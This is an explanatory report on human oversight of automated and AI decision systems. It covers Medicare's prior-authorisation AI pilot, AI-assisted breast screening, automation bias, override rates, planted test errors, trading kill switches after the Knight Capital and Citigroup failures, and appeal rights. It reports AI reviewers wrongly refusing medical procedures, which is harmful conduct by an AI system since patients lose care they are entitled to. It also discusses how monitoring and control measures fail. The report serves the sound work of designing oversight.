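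CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reported that the University of Washington's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for spinal injections. A radiologist in Oklahoma said payments that should take 15 days were taking six to eight weeks. The radiologist had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer refused the procedure because of numbness. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running the trial, said the trial aimed to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care, and that the companies were clearing the payment backlogs.

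A target for decision times can leave out part of the wait. After a company decides, the doctor still needs a tracking number from Medicare, which can take another day or more to create. The company can also dismiss an incomplete request without medical review, and the doctor then has to start again. In a June letter, the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026) asked CMS for the average, median and spread of waiting times at each stage, and for the number of dismissals. Any agency with a review queue would do well to publish the same figures, because the average wait can be short even when some people wait for months.

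TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports on a study that found use of the affected treatments fell by about 20% in the six states compared with the others. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the lost treatment was wasteful, and Medicare saves the same amount whether a patient never needed the procedure or gave up waiting for it.

### Giving more time to riskier cases

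WISeR includes one sensible way to reduce the workload. From July 2026, doctors who have submitted at least ten requests and had 90% of them approved can stop asking for approval. The company then checks no more than ten of their records a year, which gives its clinicians more time for other doctors' requests.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026, tested this approach much more rigorously. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the normal procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to one in which AI first scored the risk of cancer. In the AI group, one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the higher-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

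Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference could have been due to chance. In interim results, radiologists using AI had 44% fewer scans to read. If each scan would otherwise have had two readers, that means only about one in eight got a second reader.

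The trial shows that people can do less reviewing and get better results when an organisation chooses carefully where to use them. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving risky scans more attention, because the marks on the images probably helped too. At least one radiologist still read every scan, and any increase in missed cancers would have shown up against the comparison group.

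A benefits agency has to define risk differently. Its reviewers prevent more harm in doubtful cases where a mistake would leave someone unable to pay their rent than in the claims most likely to be fraudulent, since many of those claims will be decided correctly anyway. The ten reviewers in the earlier example have time for 1,500 proper reviews a week. They could spend most of that time on these doubtful cases, provided the agency takes no action against anyone whose file a reviewer hasn't read.

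They should also keep perhaps 200 of the 1,500 reviews for a random sample of the flags they would otherwise leave unreviewed. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, but an overpaid claimant has little reason to report the error. Without the random reviews, the agency could rank its cases badly for years without finding out.

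## Making it possible for a reviewer to disagree

A reviewer who has enough time for each file may still approve whatever the software recommends. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that people can reduce a system's risks only if they have causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see what should change), self-control (which includes the ability to keep their attention on the work), and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly).

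### The four conditions at a benefits desk

The woman in the earlier example earns $1,100 every four weeks and loses her housing benefit when two paydays fall in the same month. Before her benefit stops, a caseworker has half an hour to review the decision.

She lacks causal power if her decision doesn't last. Suppose she cancels the stop, but the software recalculates every claim overnight from the same payroll total and stops the payment again. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of control a pseudo-option. Requiring a manager to countersign every override would have the same effect if the manager never signed.

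The reviewer lacks epistemic access if her screen shows only the month's earnings, $2,200, and the limit, $1,800. The dates on the two payslips would reveal the problem. She also has to know what she is allowed to do about it, for example, whether the regulations let her spread the pay over two months.

Self-control depends partly on being awake and sober, but a dull job can also undermine it. If the last 300 stops were all correct, a reviewer's attention will probably wander. Psychologists use the term "learned carelessness" for what happens when people skip checks for a while and nothing bad follows.

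A reviewer's intentions may not fit the job if her manager rewards something else. According to the EDPS, Robodebt staff had targets that prioritized the number of debt notices over their accuracy. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both hire the strongest candidates and correct the hiring software's unfairness. A caseworker with a savings target would face a similar conflict.

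A software supplier can provide the payslip dates and a working override button. Caseworkers need both, because better information is useless to them if their overrides don't last. Only the agency can change the targets and make the work less monotonous.

Sterz and colleagues add that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an agency can't fairly blame a caseworker who lacked one of them. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome than those who had one. The experiment measured how people felt, not how well they performed, but a caseworker who feels that way may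 have little reason to study the file.

### How a wrong suggestion affects experts

The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists were significantly less accurate, regardless of experience. They could see the images and were free to disagree, so a lack of information or authority can't easily explain the result.

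One explanation, suggested by Sterz and colleagues, is that a machine's answer acts as an anchor. People who see it first tend to notice facts that fit it. A caseworker who has just read "over limit, stop" is likely to confirm that $2,200 exceeds $1,800 and may never look at the dates.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. To find out whether people improve on a machine overall, researchers have to compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together.

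### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that allowed this comparison. The table gives the average performance differences in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
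| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people did better alone than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI did better alone than people | −0.54 |

If the law requires a person to decide, the first row is the relevant one, and it suggests that AI usually helps. If the agency is considering adding a reviewer to software that already does better than its staff, the last row is more relevant, and it suggests that the reviewer may make the results worse.

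Two tasks from one study, both with the same design, illustrate the difference. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. When the task was to identify birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

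Results varied widely around these averages. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. A caseworker who can telephone an employer has information that the software lacks, so she may be more like the birdwatchers than the people judging hotel reviews.

Accuracy measures also usually treat all mistakes alike. Suppose a caseworker restores ten wrongly stopped payments and mistakenly lets fifteen overpayments continue. She has made the system less accurate but may well have prevented more harm than she caused. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is a better test for a benefits agency.

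AI has improved a lot since 2023, so it probably now outperforms people on more of these tasks. A reviewer who has only the software's data will then have less to contribute. The Swedish breast screening trial is more encouraging because radiologists using AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. But the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

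### Whether overseers correct discrimination

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested the common hope that a human reviewer will at least notice unfair treatment. In 2023 they recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants, who did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, while a "fair" version left them out.

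Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some received advice from the fair AI, some received advice from the generic AI, and some received none. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender and nationality affected the grade.

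The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed their preference for women but not for Germans. The generic AI, which strongly favoured men, led them to discriminate against women. Warning people about the bias and displaying it on the screen was not enough to make them correct it.

The professionals still often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But a fairly weak influence on each choice was enough to turn the overall pattern against women. An inspector who saw how often they rejected the advice might wrongly have concluded that they were correcting for the AI's bias.

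Overriding also cost them money. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, and they ended up earning no more than people without AI. Some overrides reflected their own preferences about gender or nationality. But earnings are an imperfect measure here, because someone who refuses on principle to use gender as a predictor might accept a lower payment.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and they were concerned that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. An agency could fix both problems without changing its software.

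### Low override rates in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, explains that the program added up points from 24 questions. Anyone with more than 59 points went into the third profile, which in practice excluded them from most employment programmes.

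The program gave every woman one extra point. A man with 59 points stayed in the second profile, while a woman who gave the same other answers had 60 and fell into the third. The ministry kept the scoring secret, and a counsellor who saw only the resulting profile could not have noticed the extra point.

Counsellors had the final say, but early statistics indicated that they changed the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. This was mostly because they lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

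In *How Context Matters* (Journal of European Social Policy, 2025), Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that research on over-reliance had focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their working conditions. Using several research methods, she found that policy, organisational, professional and technological factors influenced how staff oversaw the Polish system. ITA's seminar notice *Human in the Loop* (2025) summarises her evidence that frontline staff relied too much on the algorithm and her conclusion that people need additional safeguards.

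All four influences were present in Poland. The ministry wanted more uniform decisions, managers discouraged overrides, counsellors had too little training, and the scoring was hidden. A study of one system can't establish how much each contributed, but a course on automation bias would have achieved little in an office whose manager had prohibited overrides.

### Measures that could help

#### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

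A caseworker can avoid being anchored by the software's recommendation if she records her own decision first. She opens the woman's file, reads the payslips and enters "continue", "stop" or "need more information". The screen shows the recommendation only after she has entered her decision, and if the two differ, she looks at the file again.

Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while before their final decision seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, although people like the system less. The method also takes longer, so an agency might use it only for decisions that could do serious harm. As in the asymmetric design, the queue should include some unflagged files so that a file's arrival doesn't reveal the recommendation.

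The agency can also use the recorded first decisions to check whether combining caseworkers and software works in its own offices. Once it has established the right answers for a sample of cases, it can compare the caseworkers alone, the software alone and the final decisions, as Vaccaro and colleagues did.

The same principle applies when two people review a case. If the second reviewer has already read the first one's conclusion, that conclusion can become another anchor. The EDPS describes a parallel version of two-person review in which neither reviewer knows what the other decided.

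#### Showing uncertainty

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers a confidence score. Vaccaro and colleagues found that such scores made no significant difference on average. One possible reason is that a caseworker can't tell from "87% confident" what to check.

A more promising method is conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. For a claimant who seems to have gone abroad, the set might be "moved away" and "long hospital stay". If the set has only one answer, the software can act alone. Otherwise, a person chooses. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when they could choose only from the set.

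When the software leaves the right answer off its list, a caseworker at a benefits agency can't choose it. If the list includes the right answer 95% of the time, this would happen in about one case in 20. The agency could avoid this by letting caseworkers enter an answer that isn't on the list, but it would then have to test whether the list still improves accuracy. It should also not let software suspend a payment merely because the list contains only one answer.

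#### Explaining the recommendation

Explanations can make people trust a wrong answer. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Other research, which the EDPS also cites, found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive such as money. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect across all their experiments. Because simplicity helped in one study but did harm in another, designers can't assume that a clear explanation is safe.

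An explanation is probably more useful if the reviewer can check it against something else. "High risk because of irregular income" sounds reasonable but gives the caseworker nothing to verify. "Two payments of $1,100, dated 1 and 29 March" lets her work out that the woman is on four-week pay. An agency that can afford only one improvement to the screen should show the source records.

#### Protecting time and removing penalties

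Agencies can unintentionally discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the software. Suppose a caseworker needs ten minutes to approve a file but 25 to override the software, because an override requires a written report. In a six-hour day she can approve 36 files or override 14. If her manager counts files, each override puts her further behind. Measuring the hours she spends on reviews instead would remove that penalty.

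Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to file a report may deter people from overriding the software even when they think it is wrong. But feeling accountable can also make people more careful. The agency could get some of that benefit without favouring either choice by asking caseworkers for a one-line reason both when they approve and when they override. Managers should also say in writing that nobody will be penalised for a reasonable override that turns out to be mistaken.

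Reviewers also need some say in how they use their time. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of experts in psychology or computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's weak points or concentrating on borderline cases. Some also preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though the errors are not necessarily in those tests.

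Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI worked, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. The workshops didn't measure whether meeting these needs makes people catch more errors. Even so, a weekly hour for caseworkers to discuss overrides would take little time and would spread knowledge of problems such as four-week pay.

### What an override rate can and can't tell you

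The override rate is the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change before they take effect. Managers and inspectors like it because it is easy to calculate, but it combines the quality of the software with the quality of the reviewers:

Override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × m

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and m is the share of right recommendations that reviewers change by mistake. Very different offices can have the same rate. The following figures are invented.

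| Per 10,000 recommendations | Good software, careful reviewers | Poor software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 90 | 80 |
| Right recommendations changed by mistake | 10 | 20 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 20 | 1,940 |

The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That would be fine if they were right about 95% of the time and the police rejected the ones that were wrong, but alarming if the police were hardly checking the recommendations.

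Other evidence can make a low override rate easier to interpret. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of Polish job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. So counsellors' low override rate probably doesn't mean they thought the results were good. The recorded rate may also have missed some disagreement, because counsellors entered the interview answers themselves by choosing from a list. A counsellor could have picked an answer that led to a different profile without recording an override.

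Whether an override rate is low depends on the kind of case. In the staffing example, the software flagged 4,860 claims a week, and 3,960 of them were sound. Careful reviewers who cleared 90% of the sound claims would override about 73% of the flags. If they overrode only 5%, thousands of eligible people would still have flagged claims every week. But a 5% override rate would be surprisingly high for an annual payment rise, which takes only multiplication to calculate.

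A high override rate is ambiguous too. The software may be poor, or reviewers may be replacing sound recommendations with their own prejudices, as some US judges did with risk scores. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may even override a system to feel needed. It helps to count overrides that favour claimants separately from those that go against them, and to compare rates across groups of claimants and between reviewers. If an office assigns files at random and one caseworker overrides 0.2% of them while another overrides 6%, at least one caseworker is probably getting many wrong.

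### Using planted errors to test the reviewers

When reviewers rarely disagree with the software, an agency can find out whether the software is good or the reviewers are inattentive by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong. The EDPS describes a similar practice in airport security called Threat Image Projection. The system inserts a fictional threat into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS says this keeps screeners attentive but gives no figures for the effect.

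Planting wrong recommendations measures how attentive reviewers are, even if it doesn't make them more attentive. Suppose each office in the table plants 200 that are about as hard to spot as the system's real errors. The careful reviewers catch about 180 and the inattentive ones about eight, although both offices have an override rate of 1%.

The agency can then estimate how often the software is wrong. It also needs to plant some correct recommendations, to learn how often reviewers change those by mistake, and can then rearrange the formula:

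e = (override rate − m) ÷ (d − m)

For the inattentive office, d is 4% and m is 0.25%, so e is 0.75 ÷ 3.75, or 20%. This estimate is unreliable when reviewers catch very few errors. If they had caught four planted errors instead of eight, the estimate would have been 43%. An office whose reviewers catch so few should instead ask experienced staff to recheck a random sample of its approvals. In this example, a sample of 200 would contain about 39 mistakes.

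The planted cases must never affect a real person's money. An agency could use fictional claimants, or copies of closed claims with the names changed, and have a separate team remove them before any decision takes effect. If reviewers normally telephone employers, someone has to play the employer, or the test will measure only how well reviewers read a file. Staff should know that the agency plants cases, and managers should use the results to improve screens and workloads before considering discipline. Otherwise reviewers may protect themselves by overriding anything that looks slightly odd. The agency could detect this by including planted cases where the system's recommendation is correct and checking whether reviewers override them.

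Testing needs to be repeated because staff, software and workloads change. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously assess whether human control is effective, and that without this assessment, human control could even make matters worse for the people affected.

Planted errors can test reviewers only on mistakes that the agency already recognises. Michigan's unemployment agency, for instance, would have marked an investigator wrong for rejecting a finding that was based on quarterly averaging. To discover that a rule is faulty, an agency has to let caseworkers report their doubts to someone who can change the rule.

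## Stopping systems that act faster than people: trading and payments

A reviewer can change a decision only if the system holds it for review. In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning, when its software made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. At five seconds per trade, keeping up would have taken about 7,400 reviewers, and prices would often have moved before they finished.

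People who oversee such systems therefore work on the loop or over it. They refuse bad orders in advance by setting limits on what the software may send. They also test changes before using them, watch totals, and halt the system when the totals look wrong. A benefits agency has a slower version of the same problem when it sends out a month's payments.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router split each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure back nine years.

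In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have sent orders endlessly if anyone had switched it on, but nobody did for seven years.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

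Starting at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

At 9:30 the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders for each, averaging about 19,000 trades per customer order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

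Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one internal account. Their screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

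When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

Spread evenly over 45 minutes, a loss of $460 million is about $10.2 million a minute.

| When the orders stop | Approximate loss | Approximate saving |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 minutes | $20 million | $440 million |
| After 10 minutes | $102 million | $358 million |
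| After 45 minutes, as happened | $460 million | None |

The even rate is an assumption. Knight's losses also depended on the prices at which it later sold the shares, so the first two minutes could have cost more or less than this estimate.

An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner than any person. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were piling up, but hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have tripped almost immediately, and Knight would probably have lost less than $2 million.

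Knight knew how to build such a control, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one desk accidentally traded on test data left over from a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Allspaw's objection to hindsight fairly defends the technician who missed a server, but it is less convincing as a defence of managers who had already seen a similar accident.

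### Citigroup: a person in the loop, and 711 warnings

A system still needs limits when a person is in the loop. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's two main financial regulators, give the times of that day's events.

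| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The team that monitors the bank's own orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | The trader begins entering the order and types 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value, creating a $444 billion order |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides a list of warnings and confirms the sale |
| 08:56:40 | Selling begins; within six seconds, 284 alerts reach the covering desk |
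| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position of minus $800 million |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk |

The trader did check the order's value. The software normally calculated it by multiplying the number of units by the index price, about $7,684, but the price feed was down, so it used −1 instead. The screen showed −58,000,000, as the trader expected for a $58 million sale.

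The system then showed a single pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader overrode by clicking "Override soft warnings". Of the 349 share orders, the hard blocks removed 58, which were worth $248 billion in total. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last box that gave the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, or more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

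The covering desk didn't pass on the alerts. As European share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why. One index fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it £61.6 million in total.

The loss would have been far worse if the bank's software had sold everything at once. It was designed to spread the sale over the day, and other automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders that reached it. Less than 1% of the shares had been sold by the time the trader found the mistake. Slowing a system down is therefore a useful safeguard even before anyone notices a problem.

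#### What a hard limit would have done

In 2022, Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had a hard limit of $4 billion on the total value of an order like this one, but the London desk had no such limit. The mistaken order was 111 times the New York limit, which would have cancelled all of it before any shares were sold.

London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each company's shares. But $444 billion across 349 companies averages about $1.3 billion each, so most of the orders passed. The order triggered a soft limit of $100 million on the total, but the software couldn't calculate the total without a price, and the warning showed only that the price was missing. When software can't calculate the figure a limit depends on, it should hold the order.

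A hard limit must allow the largest legitimate order, so it catches only enormous mistakes. An order for $3.9 billion would have passed the New York limit despite being 67 times what the trader intended. Catching smaller mistakes requires a warning that people read. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. This trader might have typed 58 million into the wrong box again, so having to type the total value in dollars would have been a better test.

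Firms also need to keep their limits up to date. Citigroup had a control that suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 5%. Staff raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later. Anyone who loosens a limit for an emergency should set a date for restoring it.

### Circuit breakers

A firm's own limits help less when many firms' systems are reacting to one another. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. Automated selling continued as buyers withdrew, until an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important share-index future for five seconds. Buyers then returned and prices began to recover.

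Five seconds is long enough for orders to build up again but too short for a person to find out what is happening. Market-wide circuit breakers give people more time. The ones in place in 2010 did not trip because they required a larger fall. Under the US rules introduced in 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index halts share trading for 15 minutes during most of the day, and a 20% fall ends trading until the next day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020. During a halt, traders can find out whether prices are responding to news or to a fault, and decide which of their own systems to leave running.

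A halt also prevents people from selling when they urgently need to, and some may sell early because they expect one. A market-wide circuit breaker does not protect a firm from its own mistake either. Knight could have lost its $460 million on a day when the overall index barely moved.

### What the rules require

The SEC adopted its main rule on automated orders, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that look erroneous or exceed preset financial limits. With a few exceptions, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these limits so that customers can't loosen them (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010). The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

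The rule already applied to Knight in 2012. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm met the requirements. They hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, making it the first firm punished under the rule. Checking existing controls doesn't show which ones are missing, so an assessor should start with the possible failures and ask what would stop each one.

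The EU's rules are more specific about stopping. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a trading firm must:

- be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange it uses, and know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each one
- have both the trader and an independent risk team monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds
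- switch a strategy off automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on
- have a policy for using the kill function, and test its emergency arrangements every year, including whether it can shut down without disrupting the market

At Knight's average rate, a five-second delay would have cost about $850,000, which is small compared with the losses that followed. But Citigroup's 284 alerts arrived about as fast and had no effect, because the people who received them didn't connect them with the falling market. A kill switch also can't undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after two minutes, it would still have had to sell whatever it had bought.

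ESMA's guidance isn't binding, but it addresses both failures closely. A trader must not be able to override a hard block, even with a colleague's consent, unless the limit itself has first been thoroughly reviewed. Firms should also keep a running total of child orders and compare it with the parent order, the check that Knight disabled in 2005.

#### AI in trading

So far, these regulators have mostly fitted AI into their existing rules. ESMA says that some firms now use deep learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software turns into orders, often without human intervention. When firms set their limits, ESMA expects them to consider the full range of signals the AI might produce. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. AI trading isn't currently on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the Act's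 oversight duties for those systems don't apply.

Hard limits suit AI well, because a cap on a firm's total position works whether or not anyone understands why the model is buying. They are less effective if many firms' models sell at once for similar reasons while each firm stays within its own limits.

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's regulator, the FCA, found that all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but some hadn't clearly recorded who was responsible for those controls. Some firms that bought algorithms had a poor understanding of how the suppliers had developed them. The review doesn't discuss AI, but both weaknesses would matter at least as much with a model that is hard to explain. The regulator praises firms that test an algorithm with small trades in the real market before using it fully.

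FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the SEC, has gone further on AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Mayer Brown's *FINRA 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists FINRA's suggestions: monitor what an agent can access, log what it does, restrict its actions, and define when a human is in the loop. Human approval is practical for an agent that prepares a client's paperwork, but not for one that sends orders every second. Frequent approval prompts can also become as easy to click through as Citigroup's pop-up.

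### Designing a stop control

The person watching the system should be able to stop it without asking permission. In May 2021, a year before the London error, an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second for one company's shares. Citigroup's IT staff sought approval from a trading desk and then cancelled the order, 18 minutes after the exchange had spotted the problem. The PRA reports that the system had generated 1,066,493 orders by then. If the rate was steady, about 650,000 of them came during those 18 minutes. It isn't clear how much of the delay was due to seeking approval, but a rule that anyone on duty may stop the system and only a manager may restart it would have removed that step.

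The signal for stopping a system should be a number chosen in advance, such as a position above $50 million or twice as many orders going out as came in, and it should come from a source outside that system. In the 2021 case, a software bug disabled the control that detects duplicate orders, and the monitoring staff got no warning because their alerts depended on that control. A count from the exchange's records would still have worked.

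Stopping a trading firm's system usually means sending no more orders, but sending no payments could be the most harmful choice for a benefits agency. In the earlier example of an annual payment rise, adding 3% to 200,000 payments of $700 brings the total to $144.2 million. If someone types 30% instead, the total becomes $182 million. A hard limit set at 2% above the expected total would catch this error before the bank sent the money. The agency should then pay last month's $700, which leaves each person $21 short for a few days, instead of withholding money that people need for rent.

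The agency can limit harmful decisions in the same way. If HMRC's system had held child benefit suspensions beyond the first 500 a week until someone examined a sample, far fewer families would have lost payments before HMRC restored the wage check.

**What to do first.** Knight's engineers made things worse by attempting a repair while the system was running. A short written order of steps would help people under pressure:

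1. Disconnect the system from the market or the bank before looking for the cause.
2. Confirm from the exchange's or bank's records that nothing more is going out.
3. Work out which trades or payments have already gone through, and who needs to know.
4. Have a second person check the repair.
5. Restart with a small number of orders or payments and compare the results with what should have happened.

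The EU's yearly test is a sensible minimum for rehearsing a stop. A useful drill runs on a copy of the system, starts without warning, and measures the time from the signal to a confirmed stop. It should include the people who cover for holidays, since Citigroup's handover came eight minutes before the mistaken order went through. It should also simulate very heavy trading, because Knight's screen lagged under those conditions. EU firms already have to test their systems at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

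**What a false alarm costs.** People hesitate to stop a system that may be working properly, so the organisation should do this sum for them beforehand. Let C be the cost of an unnecessary stop and L the extra loss from waiting to investigate when the fault is real. Stopping first is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real fault is greater than:

C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose an unnecessary stop costs a trading firm $200,000 in lost business, and two minutes of investigation during a real fault would cost $20 million, as at Knight. Stopping immediately is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above about 1%. The person on duty should therefore stop the system even if the alarm is probably false, and managers should never penalise anyone for doing so.

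Even so, with 99 false alarms for every real fault, the firm would spend about $20 million on unnecessary stops for each fault it caught, and staff would be tempted to raise the threshold or ignore the signal. A cheaper approach is to slow the system down automatically when the signal is weak and stop it fully only when the signal is strong.

In a payment system, people outside the organisation may bear much of C. If an agency holds its whole payment run for a day, it loses almost nothing, but thousands of claimants may incur bank charges or miss rent payments. Those losses belong in the calculation and are a strong reason to have last month's payments ready to send.

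## Giving people someone who can reverse a decision

A stop control can prevent many further mistakes, but it doesn't undo decisions already made. Someone whose payment has stopped needs a way to appeal to a person who can change that decision.

### What a working appeal needs

Consider again the woman on four-week pay whose housing benefit stops in a month with two paydays. To get it back, she needs:

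1. Notice that arrives before the rent is due and gives the deadline for appealing.
2. Reasons she can check. "Over limit" gives her nothing to dispute, whereas "$2,200 in March, from paydays on 1 and 29 March" shows her the mistake.
3. A person she can reach by telephone or at an office, as well as online.
4. A chance to add facts the system lacked, such as the terms of her job.
5. An official with the power to restore the payment and keep it restored.
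6. No loss of money while she waits.

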